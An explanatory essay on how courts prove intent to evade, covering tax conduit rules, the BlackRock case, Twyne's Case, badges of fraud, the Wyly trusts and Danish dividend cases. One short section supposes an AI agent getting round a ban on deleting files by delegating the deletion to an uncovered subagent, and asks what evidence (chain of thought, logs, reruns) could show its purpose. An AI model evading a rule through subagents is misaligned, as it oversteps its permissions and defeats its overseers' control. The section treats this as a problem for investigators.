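# Proving intent to evade: how courts infer it, and whether an AI system could be read the same way

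## What has to be proved, and with what evidence

Many legal rules depend on why a person did something as well as what they did. A large group of these, called anti-avoidance rules, cancel the benefit of an arrangement that complies with the wording of the law but exists to escape its effect. They are common in tax law, and rules on political donations, bank reporting and debtors' property serve a similar purpose. The rules often concern people who use an intermediary to do something they cannot do directly, or could do directly only at a disadvantage. These people seldom admit it, so courts infer their reasons from documents, testimony, timing and payments. In 2025 and 2026, researchers investigating AI systems faced a similar problem when a system did something troubling and they wanted to know why.

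The Internal Revenue Service's *§ 1.881–3* (2010) lets US officials disregard a conduit, meaning a company that receives money only to pass it on. In an example modeled on those in the regulation, a parent company is based in a country that has no tax treaty with the United States. It owns a US company and a finance company in a second country, whose treaty with the United States exempts interest from US tax. If the parent lends the US company $10 million at 8 percent, the United States taxes the $800,000 of annual interest at 30 percent, or $240,000. If the parent instead puts the $10 million into the finance company, which makes the loan, the interest is free of US tax.

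Under the regulation, the finance company's residence in a treaty country is not enough by itself to establish a tax avoidance plan. The US Treasury's explanation in the Federal Register (1995) sets two separate conditions for related companies like these: the intermediary's participation must reduce the tax, and it must be part of a plan with avoidance of that tax among its principal purposes. A group may have a finance company because one office handles all its borrowing. In another of the regulation's examples, a parent borrows from financial institutions abroad and lends some of the money to its US company. This could in theory save tax, because the institutions would have had to supply certain forms to lend to the US company tax-free. But they would very probably have supplied them, so there is no avoidance plan and the parent is not a conduit.

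The regulation also narrows the question to why the *intermediary* is involved. The US company may have a legitimate need for the $10 million, such as building a factory, but that doesn't explain why it borrowed through an intermediary.

### Purpose, motive, knowledge and effect

An evasive purpose here means the aim of using an arrangement or another party to get a result that a rule bars a person from getting directly. It is easily confused with several related ideas, which English tax judges have spent decades distinguishing. In *BlackRock HoldCo 5 LLC v HMRC*, Lady Justice Falk (2024) reviewed the older cases for the Court of Appeal.

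An effect is whatever an act brings about, whether or not the person wanted it. Suppose a doctor flies to the Riviera to treat a patient who is also a friend, and stays a week. If he went only to treat the patient, the pleasant week is an effect of the trip. If the week was any part of his reason for going, it was also a purpose, although the flight and the bill would be the same.

Motive is harder to assess. In *Mallalieu v Drummond* (1983) a barrister claimed a tax deduction for the dark clothes she wore in court, which she had bought thinking only of the profession's dress rules. The House of Lords held that she also had the purpose of being warm and decently dressed, whether or not it crossed her mind. In a later case an accounting firm paid the moving costs, including new curtains, of partners it had asked to relocate. The firm's motive was to advance its business, but the curtains could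 only have been meant to make a comfortable home. On this view a purpose can exist without anyone consciously thinking about it. This makes purpose easier to prove, but it also means that almost any foreseeable result could be relabelled as a purpose. Falk limited that risk by insisting that only *some* inevitable results count. Tax relief is an inevitable result of much business borrowing, and she thought Parliament could not have meant to put every such loan under suspicion.

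For the same reason, knowledge does not prove purpose, since directors who borrow will normally know that the interest is deductible. The difference matters even more in criminal law. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two American prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to remove the explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. Prosecutors used this to prove intent, and three officers were convicted at trial. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as anyone else. The government dropped that case four days into the trial. *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough for liability as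 an accomplice. The FedEx case is weak authority for this, since the government never explained the dismissal and no court ruled on the point, but the contrast between ordinary service and tailored help is useful.

### How much evasive purpose is enough

People usually act for several reasons, so a statute has to specify how important the forbidden one must have been. Suppose the finance company in the opening example does coordinate the group's borrowing, and this was the more important reason for using it, while the treaty was a lesser but still serious one. The middle column below describes that case.

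| The rule applies if the evasive purpose is... | Tax is the only reason | Tax is the lesser of two weighty reasons | Tax is a minor extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sole purpose | yes | no | no |
| the dominant purpose | yes | no | no |
| one of the main or principal purposes | yes | yes | no |
| any purpose at all | yes | yes | yes |

The US conduit regulation belongs in the third row. It finds an avoidance purpose in an example with nearly these facts, and under it avoidance can be a principal purpose even when other purposes outweigh it. The barrister's case belongs in the last row because the law allowed her deduction only for money spent "wholly and exclusively" on her profession, so a single private purpose defeated her claim.

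Canada has recently moved from one row to another. Its general anti-avoidance rule used to spare transactions carried out primarily for non-tax reasons. Advisor.ca's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* quotes the Supreme Court of Canada to that effect: if every step in a series had a primarily non-tax purpose, the rule could not touch the benefit. The Government of Canada's *Fall Economic Statement Implementation Act, 2023* (2024) replaced that test for transactions from 1 January 2024. A transaction that produces a tax benefit is now an avoidance transaction unless one may reasonably consider that obtaining the benefit was *not* one of its main purposes. Bloomberg Law's *Plan to Change Canada's Tax Avoidance Rule Raises More Questions* gives the stated reason, which was consistency with other modern anti-avoidance rules. A group with a stronger business reason and a substantial tax reason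 would have passed the old test and would fail the new one, on the same emails and the same accounts. (Failing it does not end the case in Canada. The transaction must also misuse or abuse the tax legislation.)

### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Direct evidence of a purpose is a statement of it by the person who had it, such as an email from the finance director that reads "lend it through the treaty company so we don't pay the 30 percent". Circumstantial evidence is facts from which a court infers the purpose. The conduit regulation lists several such facts, a practice that goes back at least to *Twyne's Case* in 1601. For instance, officials ask whether the finance company could have made the loan out of its own money, and how long it held the parent's money before lending it on. In one of the regulation's examples, a gap of twelve months is short enough to be evidence of a plan,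 though not conclusive evidence.

A court may convict on circumstantial evidence, which is sometimes better than testimony because a witness has an interest in the answer. BlackRock illustrates this because the testimony and the circumstances supported different conclusions.

In 2009 the BlackRock group bought Barclays' asset management business for about $13.5 billion. To acquire the US part, it set up a chain of American companies. One in the middle, LLC5, was resident in Britain for tax. Another group company lent LLC5 $4 billion, and LLC5 put its funds into shares of the company that made the purchase. LLC5 claimed the interest on the loans as a deduction in Britain, and other BlackRock companies there could use that deduction against their own profits. The UK rule denied relief to the extent that the loans had a tax advantage as a main purpose.

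The direct evidence favoured BlackRock. LLC5's board minutes recorded advice that there was "no element of tax avoidance" and that the directors should judge the deal without counting any UK tax advantage. One director, Richard Kushel, testified that he had no reason to think he had departed from that advice. The first tribunal believed him, and the tax authority's counsel never put it to him that the board must have been thinking about tax.

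Falk still found that tax was a main purpose. She asked why LLC5 took the loans and looked at the circumstances around the meeting. The accounting firm EY had proposed a UK company in order to use Britain's "generous tax regime for interest deductions". The group had then redesigned the structure to fix problems that the UK company created, which left LLC5 without control of the business it was helping to buy. The directors' briefing was largely about tax, and nothing else explained why the money went through Britain. Falk did not accuse Kushel of lying. In her view, whether the loans were a good deal for LLC5 was a separate question from why LLC5 took them, and honest directors could leave tax out of the first. She also accepted that LLC5 had a commercial main purpose, because it stood to make large profits on its shares. BlackRock would have won on that finding if the rule had required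 tax to be the sole purpose.

EY's proposal is direct evidence of what EY had in mind. It is circumstantial evidence of the LLC5 directors' purpose, and only because they knew the plan and carried it out.

### Who must prove it, and how firmly

The burden of proof decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal case, the prosecution bears it. In civil tax disputes in Britain and the United States, the taxpayer usually bears it and has to show that the assessment is wrong. Statutes shift the burden through presumptions. Under the conduit regulation, a related finance company whose own staff actively arrange the loans and manage their risks is presumed not to be part of an avoidance plan, and the official must establish that it is. Under Canada's new wording, by contrast, the result is avoidance "unless" the facts reasonably support another reading.

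The standard of proof is how sure the court must be. Civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. American law also has a standard in between, clear and convincing evidence. The conduit regulation requires this of a taxpayer in one situation, when an unrelated intermediary has made a guaranteed loan and the taxpayer wants to show that the intermediary would have lent on much the same terms without the parent's money. Courts do not work in percentages, but if a judge thought an evasive purpose about 70 percent likely, the tax authority would win a civil case on that evidence and a prosecutor would lose a criminal one.

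### Discovery, privilege and missing evidence

Most of the useful evidence starts out with the party who would rather not show it. Discovery, which English lawyers call disclosure, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. An American civil case runs roughly as follows.

Once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant material and stop any routine deletion that would destroy it. After the suit begins, the opponent requests categories of documents, such as all messages about why the group chose the finance company. The party then searches its files and produces the relevant documents, including those that hurt its case, or objects with reasons. Lawyers also question witnesses under oath in depositions before trial and confront them with the documents. English civil procedure generally leaves such questioning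 to the trial, and a party that does not challenge a witness then may not get another chance. Falk refused to send the BlackRock case back for a new hearing of the evidence because that would have given the tax authority a second chance to question a witness it had failed to challenge.

Legal privilege lets a party withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made for the purpose of legal advice and, under related rules, material prepared for litigation. This keeps much of the evidence of purpose out of court, since the frankest account of an arrangement is often in the adviser's letter. Privilege protects what client and lawyer told each other, but not the underlying facts, such as the dates and amounts of payments. In England it does not extend to accountants' tax advice. A party can lose it by disclosing the advice or by relying on it ("our lawyers told us this was fine"). It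 also does not apply where the client sought the advice to further a crime or fraud. Ordinary tax avoidance is neither, so this exception does not cover advice about it.

When evidence has disappeared, a court may sometimes draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing material would have hurt the party who lost it. American federal courts used to disagree about when they could do this. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, five of the federal appeal circuits had accepted that negligence could be enough in at least some circumstances. A uniform standard for electronic data took effect on 1 December 2015, and Allman (2024) examines it in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*. The court asks whether the party should have preserved the data, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether the data cannot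 be recovered from any other source. If all three are true and the loss harmed the opponent, the court may order measures that do no more than repair the harm. It may presume that the data were unfavourable only if the party *intended* to deprive the opponent of them.

An opponent who wants the court to infer from a company's deletion of emails why it used an intermediary must first prove why it deleted them. The evidence for that is usually circumstantial too, such as a deletion the day after a demand for the files.

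### The same question about an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Some agents can start or instruct another agent, called a subagent, to do part of the work. Suppose a rule bars an agent from deleting certain files, and the agent gives the job to a subagent that the rule doesn't cover. As with the loan, this could have an innocent explanation, since agents also delegate to save time or because a subagent has the right tools. What evidence could be used here in place of the emails, witnesses and bank records?

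The closest equivalent to the emails is the instruction that the agent wrote to the subagent, together with the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Logs of commands and permissions, like bank records, show what happened and when, but not why. One can also question the model as one would a witness, but its answer would deserve at least as much caution as courts apply to a director's account of his own purpose.

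In BlackRock, the first tribunal found that LLC5 would have taken the loans even if the tax advantage had vanished at the last minute. Falk gave this finding no weight, partly because it was entirely hypothetical. The court could not rerun the directors' November 2009 decision under a different tax law, but an investigator can restart a model from the same point with the prohibition removed and see whether it still delegates to the subagent. The result needs careful interpretation because a single rerun might differ from the original by chance. Just Security notes that generative models often respond differently to identical inputs.

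## Twyne's Case and the badges of fraud

English courts were inferring evasive purposes from circumstances long before there was an income tax. A statute of 1571 cancelled any transfer of property that a debtor made to "hinder, delay, or defraud" his creditors. A debtor who gives his goods to a friend and keeps using them enjoys property that his creditors cannot seize, which the law does not let him do directly.

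In the version of *Twyne's Case* that most lawyers learn, a Hampshire farmer named Pierce owed £400 to Twyne and £200 to another creditor, who sued him. While the suit was pending, Pierce secretly conveyed everything he owned to Twyne to settle the £400 debt. But he kept the goods, sold some, and went on shearing the sheep and marking them as his own. When the sheriff's men came to seize goods for the £200, Twyne and his friends resisted, claiming that everything now belonged to Twyne. The Star Chamber, a royal court of judges and privy counsellors, held that the conveyance was fraudulent. Edward Coke, the attorney general who prosecuted the case, later published the report that courts still cite.

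Coke gave six signs, or badges, of fraud:

- The gift covered everything, even Pierce's clothes. A man paying an honest debt keeps what he needs to live on, unless he does not expect to lose any of it.
- Pierce stayed in possession and used the goods as his own, which a genuine buyer would seldom allow.
- He made the gift in secret. An honest sale rarely needs secrecy, but a debtor gains by it because creditors who know nothing do nothing.
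- He made it while the lawsuit was pending, when he had the most reason to put his goods out of reach.
- There was a trust between the two men, meaning that Twyne held the title while Pierce kept the benefit.
- The deed declared that the gift was made "honestly, truly, and bona fide". People seldom write this unless they expect someone to doubt it.

Waalt's *STAC 5/A23/21r*, a page on a legal history wiki, reproduces a different account by John Hawarde, who also reported Star Chamber cases. He dated the hearing to 28 April 1602 and put Pierce's debt to Twyne at £1,100. His seven badges include a false early date on the deed, Pierce's keeping the document himself, and "the intent to defraud other creditors", which is what the badges were supposed to prove. The court also had direct evidence of intent. The scrivener who wrote out the deed testified that its purpose was to defraud the other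 creditors, and according to Hawarde, Twyne more or less confessed. Because the court had this evidence, the most famous case on inferring intent from circumstances does not show whether the circumstances alone would have been enough.

The transfer to Twyne may not even have been a sham. *Kadens on Twyne's Case* (Ernst, 2020) reports that the legal historian Emily Kadens went back to the trial documents and found that Coke had the facts wrong. *Of Sheep, Twyne’s Case, and a Better Story* (Credit Slips, 2020) summarises her findings. Pierce had conveyed his assets to Twyne years before the fight with the sheriff's men. In return, Twyne seems to have forgiven some of Pierce's debts and taken on others he owed to third parties. Twyne may have been a kind of local banker, and the deed may have been something like security for a loan. Coke's real interest was the violent resistance to the Crown's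 officers.

Kadens's account weakens the badges based on timing and possession. A farmer who borrows against his flock has to keep shearing it, and English law then offered lenders little security over goods that stayed with the borrower. How strongly a badge points to fraud depends on what honest people do in the same position, and Coke's report contains almost nothing about that. Kadens's account still does not clear Pierce and Twyne, since the scrivener's testimony remains and the dates on the deeds may be false.

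### The modern list

Most American states have adopted some version of a model statute drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that writes laws for states to enact. Section 4(b) of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act* (2014) lets a court that is deciding what a debtor intended consider, among other things, whether:

1. the transfer went to an insider, such as a relative or a company director
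2. the debtor kept possession or control of the property
3. the debtor disclosed or concealed the transfer
4. someone had already sued the debtor or threatened to
5. the transfer took in nearly everything the debtor owned
6. the debtor fled
7. the debtor hid assets or moved them out of reach
8. the debtor received roughly what the property was worth
9. the debtor was insolvent or soon became so
10. the transfer came shortly before or after a substantial new debt
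11. the debtor transferred the essential assets of a business to a creditor with a claim on them, who transferred them to an insider.

Items 2 to 5 come from Coke. The drafters left out his point about declarations of honesty in the deed, which they no longer regard as significant evidence. Item 11 covers a particular use of an intermediary. In one case the drafters cite, a lender foreclosed on a steel company's assets at five o'clock on a Friday and passed them to an affiliate of the company, and the affiliate opened for business on Monday morning.

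Every badge on the list also appears in honest transactions, so courts rarely infer intent from one alone. *May I See Your Badge(s)?*, a guide for bankruptcy practitioners by the law firm McLane Middleton, quotes a federal appeals court's rule that one badge "may spur mere suspicion", while several together can be conclusive unless there is significantly clear evidence of a legitimate purpose.

Courts disagree about whether several badges together create a presumption of fraud. The drafters' official comment treats the badges as evidence that creates no presumption, so a judge who sees five of them may still be unpersuaded. In *A.G. Cullen*, an Illinois appeal court found enough badges to presume fraud. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *A.G. Cullen Construction, Inc. v. Burnham Partners, LLC* (2015), a company had stopped paying the builder of its warehouse, and the company's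 owner began liquidating the company before an arbitrator could rule on the builder's claim. A presumption matters most when the debtor offers no explanation, because it can then decide the case by itself.

### How a transferor answers the signs

The debtor can seldom deny the facts, so he usually has to show that they fit an honest transaction. The Uniform Law Commission tells courts to weigh evidence against intent as well as for it. In one of its examples, a daughter transferred all her assets to her mother, which fits two items on the list, but the transfer stood because the mother paid full value and took possession. In another, a lawsuit was pending or threatened, but the debtor was solvent, received an adequate price and acted in good faith. These facts are strong evidence against intent because they remove what the debtor would have gained. If he has sold his land for its full value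 and moved out, his creditors can pursue the money instead.

A sale can be fraudulent even at an adequate price, since money is easier to hide than land. A California court set aside one such sale after the debtor had sold everything he owned and sent the proceeds abroad. The North Carolina General Assembly has added a factor that doesn't depend on price, namely whether the debtor made the transfer in the course of legitimate estate or tax planning.

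A sincere belief that the plan was lawful does not help the debtor. In *Shapiro v. Wilgus* (1932), a Pennsylvania businessman wanted a court-appointed receiver to hold off his creditors. State law allowed this for companies but not for sole traders, so he formed a company and transferred his assets to it. The Supreme Court accepted that he thought this was fair but still held the transfer voidable, because its purpose was to obstruct his creditors.

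A recipient who gave reasonably equivalent value in good faith has a separate defence, and keeps the property even if the debtor's intent is proved. Twyne had given value, but the court found that he lacked good faith.

### The Wyly trusts

Courts also use badges of fraud to decide whether a taxpayer meant to cheat the tax authority. Sam and Charles Wyly, two brothers from Texas, had grown rich from businesses including Sterling Software and Michaels Stores. In 1992 they began moving stock options into trusts in the Isle of Man in exchange for annuities, or promises of regular payments later. The scheme's promoter told them the trusts could sell the shares free of US tax. His plan required the brothers to give up all control of the options.

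In a later securities fraud case, a federal court in New York found that the brothers should have been taxed on some of the trusts as if they owned them. Everyone then agreed that the family had underpaid its income tax for years, and the remaining dispute was whether it had done so fraudulently. Sam and Dee, Charles's widow, had both filed for bankruptcy, so the question went to a bankruptcy judge, Barbara Houser. Her opinion appears in Tax Notes' *Businessman's Use of Offshore Trusts Was Fraudulent, Court Says* (2016). The Internal Revenue Service had to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

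Houser's opinion works through twelve badges. Six are standard in tax cases: understating income, concealing income or assets, giving false or incredible testimony, offering implausible explanations, filing false documents and failing to cooperate with the authorities. The other six are particular to the Wylys:

- the complexity of the offshore system
- their willingness to commit securities fraud to keep it secret
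- their failure to resolve conflicting legal advice about the 1992 trusts
- false documents supporting trusts set up in 1994 and 1995
- their use of the system as the "family piggy bank"
- the planned insolvency of companies that owed the annuities (an annuity from a company that is meant to run out of money is a poor price for valuable options).

Sharyl Robertson, who worked in the family's Dallas office, wrote a memo in 1991 after attending the promoter's seminar. Four of the six goals she listed concerned tax. This proves a tax motive, but deferring tax can be lawful, and she also recorded the promoter's advice to "rely on law not secrecy" and to file every available tax form.

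Francis Webb, who worked for one of the trustees, wrote the other in September 1995, after meeting Robertson and the brothers' lawyer, Michael French. A new office in the Cayman Islands would keep records "which should not be seen in the USA". Robertson and French were anxious to leave no trail suggesting that anyone in the United States controlled the trusts. People in Dallas would therefore communicate only by telephone, and the trustees would send formal written recommendations to the trusts' "protectors", who were Robertson and French. The paperwork would then show proposals coming from the trustees, when the trustees were in fact receiving the Wylys' wishes.

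Webb's memo is strong evidence of what Robertson and French wanted. Connecting it to the brothers takes a further step, as it did with EY's proposal in BlackRock. Houser made that connection, finding that Sam and Charles had set up the Cayman office partly for secrecy and partly to make the records harder for creditors, including the tax authority, to obtain.

Sam's defence was that he had relied on professionals. Real reliance on competent advice can excuse a taxpayer, because someone who follows his lawyer's honest mistake has not tried to cheat. But in 1993 Charles Lubar, a prominent tax lawyer, had told French there was a "significant risk" that the brothers would be taxed as owners of the 1992 trusts. The manager of the Cayman office learned of this only in 2003, when she happened to meet Lubar. Many witnesses testified that the news had surprised them, and Houser noted that Sam was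 not among them. French was also hardly an independent adviser, since the Wylys set his total pay from their businesses and from 1996 guaranteed him at least $1.5 million a year.

The defence also called an expert, who testified that many lawyers in the 1990s had been unsure about the law on foreign trusts. Houser gave this little weight because the expert did not know whether the Wylys or their advisers had been unsure. Some evidence favoured the brothers, since they let their lawyers approach the tax authority anonymously about a settlement after Lubar repeated his warning. Houser still found that Sam had committed tax fraud.

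Houser reached the opposite result for Dee, although Dee had filed joint returns with Charles that left out income from the same system. Dee had raised five children, had no part in her husband's business and did not discuss it with him. Houser considered whether Dee had been wilfully blind, meaning that she had deliberately avoided finding out, and concluded that Dee had not committed tax fraud. She also granted Dee innocent spouse relief, which releases one spouse from tax that the other caused a joint return to understate. Charles had died in 2011 and was not a party, though the securities judgment was against his estate. The badges came from how the trusts operated, and they proved intent only for someone who helped operate them.

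### Adding signs together

A calculation with invented numbers shows why several signs together can prove fraud when one sign can't. Suppose there is one fraudulent transfer for every four honest ones, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. Suppose each of three signs appears in 60 percent of fraudulent transfers and 20 percent of honest ones, making it three times as likely to appear in a fraudulent transfer. If the signs are independent, each one present multiplies the odds of fraud by three.

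| Signs present (illustrative) | Odds of fraud | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none considered yet | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| one | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |
| two, independent | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| three, independent | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |
| three, but two share one cause | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |

With one sign, fraud is still less likely than not. With three it is likely, although none of them is any stronger than before.

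The last row assumes that one of the signs adds nothing new. Suppose a man sells his house to his brother and keeps living there. That sale has two badges, because the buyer is an insider and the seller has kept possession. But brothers often let each other stay, even after an honest sale, so the family relationship may explain both. Counting them separately would raise the probability from 69 to 87 percent without any new evidence. That could decide a case like the Wylys', where the standard was clear and convincing evidence.

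Coke counted the same fact twice in *Twyne's Case*. He listed Pierce's possession of the goods as one sign of fraud and the trust between Pierce and Twyne as another, but his evidence for the trust was that Pierce had possession. The Wyly badges overlap too, since concealing assets and committing securities fraud to protect a secret system involve some of the same secrecy. Houser's twelve headings are therefore not all independent, though she had plenty of other evidence.

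Courts do not calculate like this, mainly because they lack the numbers. No one has counted how often honest debtors keep possession or fail to record a deed, and the disputes that reach a judge are a poor sample of all transfers. The starting odds are even harder to justify, because they express a view of the defendant before the court has heard any evidence about him. In *People v. Collins* (1968), California's Supreme Court reversed a robbery conviction after a prosecutor had multiplied guessed frequencies for the robbers' features. He had treated a beard and a moustache as independent, although bearded men usually have both.

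A judge can apply the same reasoning without numbers by asking whether, given what the court already knows, an honest person would have been much less likely than a dishonest one to leave this further sign. Webb's memo about hiding records and the removal of those records to the Cayman Islands are largely one sign. The false documents behind the 1994 and 1995 trusts are a separate sign, because a family that only wanted privacy would not have needed them.

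## Companies that pass the money on: Aiken, Northern Indiana and the Danish dividend cases

When a corporate group puts a company between the payer of interest or dividends and the final recipient, that company's accounts show how much money came in and went out, and when. Courts have used these figures to decide whether the money was really the company's own and why the group put the company there. The figures are usually much better evidence of what happened to the money than of anyone's reasons.

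### Two American loans

In April 1963 a US company, Mechanical Products, borrowed $2.25 million at 4 percent from its ultimate parent in the Bahamas. The interest was $90,000 a year, and the US tax on it was 30 percent, or $27,000. The United States Tax Court's *Aiken Indus., Inc. v. Comm* (1971) describes how the group responded. On 30 March 1964 it formed a company, Industrias, in Honduras, whose treaty with the United States exempted interest "received by" a Honduran company. The next day the Bahamian parent gave Industrias the right to collect the loan. In return it took nine notes from Industrias for $250,000 each, also at 4 percent, which it could call in at any time. Mechanical Products then paid its $90,000 a year to Industrias, which owed the same amount to the Bahamian parent.

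The court accepted Industrias as a validly formed Honduran company, not a sham, and the treaty's definition required nothing more. But the court read "received by" to mean receiving money as one's own, with complete control over it, which Industrias lacked because it had to pay out exactly what it collected. Since the exchange left Industrias no better off and everyone involved belonged to one corporate group, Judge Quealy found no business reason for it and concluded that its only purpose was to obtain the exemption. He cited no memo or testimony about why the group had done it.

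His inference is unusually strong because the loan was already a year old when Industrias was brought in. The borrower, the amount, the rate and the company that ended up with the interest all stayed the same, so Mechanical Products' need for money couldn't explain the change. There was a little evidence on the other side. In 1965 Industrias collected about $175,000 of interest from US companies, including Mechanical Products, and owed the Bahamian parent about $170,000, leaving a little for a small office and about $170 of Honduran tax. But it had invested only in companies that the parent owned, and it made nothing on this loan.

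When the group wrote to the US tax authority to claim the exemption, it did not mention that the loan had come from the Bahamas. The court held that the group could not rely on the authority's failure to object, and denied the exemption without finding that the group had been dishonest. The court imposed no penalty for the missing tax return, because Mechanical Products had followed its lawyers' advice.

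Northern Indiana Public Service, a utility, used a similar structure in 1981 and won in court. It needed money for construction when American interest rates were around 20 percent. European investors would lend at lower rates, but the 30 percent tax would have cancelled the saving. If they had insisted on 17.25 percent after tax, the utility would have had to pay about 24.6 percent. It therefore formed a subsidiary, Finance, in the Netherlands Antilles, whose treaty exempted the interest. Finance borrowed $70 million from the investors at 17.25 percent and lent it to the utility at 18.25 percent. The Seventh Circuit's *Northern Indiana Public Service Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1997) gives the figures.

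| | Aiken | Northern Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Debt owed to the middle company | $2,250,000 | $70,000,000 |
| Rate it received | 4% | 18.25% |
| Rate it paid | 4% | 17.25% |
| Interest received each year | $90,000 | $12,775,000 |
| Interest owed each year | $90,000 | $12,075,000 |
| Margin | none | $700,000 |
| Final recipient | the Bahamian parent | unrelated investors |

Finance's margin was one percentage point, or $2.8 million over four years, about 5.5 percent of the interest it received. In *Northern Ind. Pub. Serv. Co. v. Commissioner* (1995), the United States Tax Court held that Finance was in the business of borrowing and lending at a profit, and the appeals court agreed.

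The margin proved that Finance had earned money of its own, which it then reinvested, but not that the purpose was innocent. Both sides accepted that the utility had borrowed through Finance to avoid the 30 percent tax, and they disagreed only about whether this mattered. Under the law at the time, a company with some real business activity could keep the treaty exemption whatever the motive for creating it, and the appeal court thought that even Finance's "minimal" activity was enough.

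The tax authority argued that the $700,000 was just a fee for letting the utility use Finance's address. The argument has some merit, since the utility owned Finance, guaranteed its debts, and received its remaining assets when it closed in 1986. But I think the $70 million from outside investors is better evidence of real business than the margin, which a group can create on its own by choosing two interest rates.

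### The conduit regulation

Congress authorised a stricter approach in 1993, and the US conduit regulation has applied to payments since September 1995. According to the IRS's *Conduit Arrangements Regulations* (1995), the explanation published with the regulation, a middle company that receives and pays nearly the same amounts gives evidence that it served no business purpose, but a difference between the amounts does not necessarily mean that it served one.

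The tax avoidance plan that the regulation requires can be informal and unwritten, and one party to the arrangement can form it alone, but it must exist by the time the last linked transaction takes place. Tax Notes' *Conduit financing arrangements* reproduces the regulation's text, which lists four factors for officials to weigh.

- **Tax saved.** Officials compare the tax due under the arrangement with the tax due if the money had gone directly to the real lender. A saving can be significant because it is large in dollars or because it is a large share of the bill. This measures an effect, though a large saving gives a group more reason to have wanted it.
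- **Ability to lend without the advance.** A finance company that already had $10 million to spare could have made the loan anyway. If it had nothing until the parent's money arrived, it looks more like a channel for that money.
- **Time between the two transactions.** A short gap is evidence of a plan and a long one is evidence against it, because over a long period the parent is more likely to have funded the company for some other reason. The order matters less. In one example the finance company lends first and the parent supplies the money six months later, and there is still a plan because they had intended this from the start.
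- **Ordinary course of business.** A foreign manufacturer borrows $100 million from its parent and later ships $30 million of components on credit to an affiliate in the United States. The credit is technically a loan of the parent's money through a middle company, but manufacturers ship goods on credit all the time, and this counts as evidence against a plan.

Another pair of examples shows that a change in behaviour can be evidence of purpose. A foreign company keeps a deposit at an American bank to pay for its trade in the United States, and the bank lends $5 million to the company's US subsidiary. While the deposit stays at about the level the trade requires, it suggests an ordinary bank account. Five years later the deposit is far above that level, and the next day the bank lends the subsidiary more. Without the tax, the company would have lent the money itself. The excess deposit is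 evidence of a plan, because the trade does not explain it.

A finance company gets the presumption in its favour only if its own staff manage its loans and their risks and run its daily business in the treaty country, and its involvement is expected to save costs. In one example, a finance company with 50 employees borrows yen, immediately swaps them for dollars and lends the dollars to a US affiliate. It does not get the presumption for that loan, because the swap leaves no risk for its staff to manage.

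Even a company that qualifies for the presumption can lose it. In another example, the same finance company borrows from its parent at 5 percent, lends at 8 percent and manages the currency risk itself. An official may still infer a plan, because the two loans were about ten weeks apart and the company could not have made its loan without the one from its parent. The margin is three times the one in Northern Indiana.

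This regulation does not cover debts as old as the utility's, but the utility would probably have lost under it. Finance was its subsidiary and saved it tax, and everyone agreed that the utility had borrowed through Finance for that reason. A similar bond issue today would normally be harmless, because Congress stopped taxing most interest of this kind in 1984 and a middle company would save no tax.

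The regulation also requires companies to keep board minutes and advisers' papers about a loan's structure, so officials can examine more than payment records. The IRS expected courts to overturn an official's finding only for abuse of discretion, so a company that goes to court usually has to do more than offer another plausible reading of the facts.

### The European test for abuse

Under EU law, a subsidiary in one member state can generally pay dividends to a parent company in another without withholding tax. In the years at issue, Denmark otherwise taxed many dividends leaving the country at 28 percent. A group whose owners were outside the EU therefore had a reason to put a parent company inside the EU.

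On 26 February 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided two sets of Danish cases about such companies. *N Luxembourg 1* concerned interest. Meijburg's *CJEU decision beneficial owner concept under Interest and Royalties Directive* describes the arrangements as series of loans through holding companies in other member states. *T Danmark* concerned dividends from two companies. Schjødt's *Beneficial ownership Supreme Court decision in Danish cases on dividends* identifies them as TDC, a Danish telecoms company, and the Danish subsidiary of NetApp, an American data storage company.

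NetApp held its foreign subsidiaries through a company in Bermuda, which has no tax treaty with Denmark. In 2005 the following happened:

- 9 May: the Bermuda company formed a company in Cyprus, with $2,000 of paid-in capital.
- 16 September: it sold the Danish company to the Cyprus company for €90 million, on credit.
- 28 September: the Danish company approved a dividend of €76 million to the Cyprus company.
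- 25 October: the Danish company received €76 million from its own Dutch subsidiary.
- 27 October: it paid €76 million to the Cyprus company.
- 28 October: the Cyprus company paid €76 million to the Bermuda company, as part of what it owed for the shares.

A direct dividend to Bermuda would have cost about €21 million in Danish tax. The Cyprus company had the money for one day.

The Court of Justice held that an abuse of EU law has two parts. The objective part is that the arrangement meets a rule's conditions on paper but defeats its purpose. The subjective part is that someone intended to gain an advantage from the rule by creating those conditions artificially. National courts can infer this intention from objective and consistent indications, provided that the companies have had a chance to answer them.

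The judgment is less clear about how important the tax advantage has to be. One passage requires it to be the "essential aim" of the transactions, but another requires only that it be one of the principal objectives. A group with equally good business and tax reasons could win under the first wording and lose under the second.

The indications for dividends are these.

**Quick onward payment.** The company passes on all or nearly all of the dividend, soon after receiving it, to someone who could not have claimed the exemption. This is strong evidence that the company did not use the money, but weaker evidence of intent, because a company can also pass money on promptly to settle a genuine debt. Prosecutors look for a similar pattern when someone passes on another person's political donation.

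To decide whether a company has any real activity, judges can look at its management, balance sheet, costs, staff and premises. The Cyprus company paid its directors $571 in fees in one financial year and $915 in another. It lent to group subsidiaries and managed some cash, but made no taxable profit. What counts as real activity depends on the type of business, and a company that only holds shares needs much less of it than a factory does.

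A duty to pass dividends on is easy to prove when a contract imposes it. Without such a contract, a court can still find that the duty existed in fact if the company was never free to use and enjoy the money. The Cyprus company had almost no capital and had borrowed €90 million from its own parent to buy the shares, so it is hard to see what else it could have done with €76 million.

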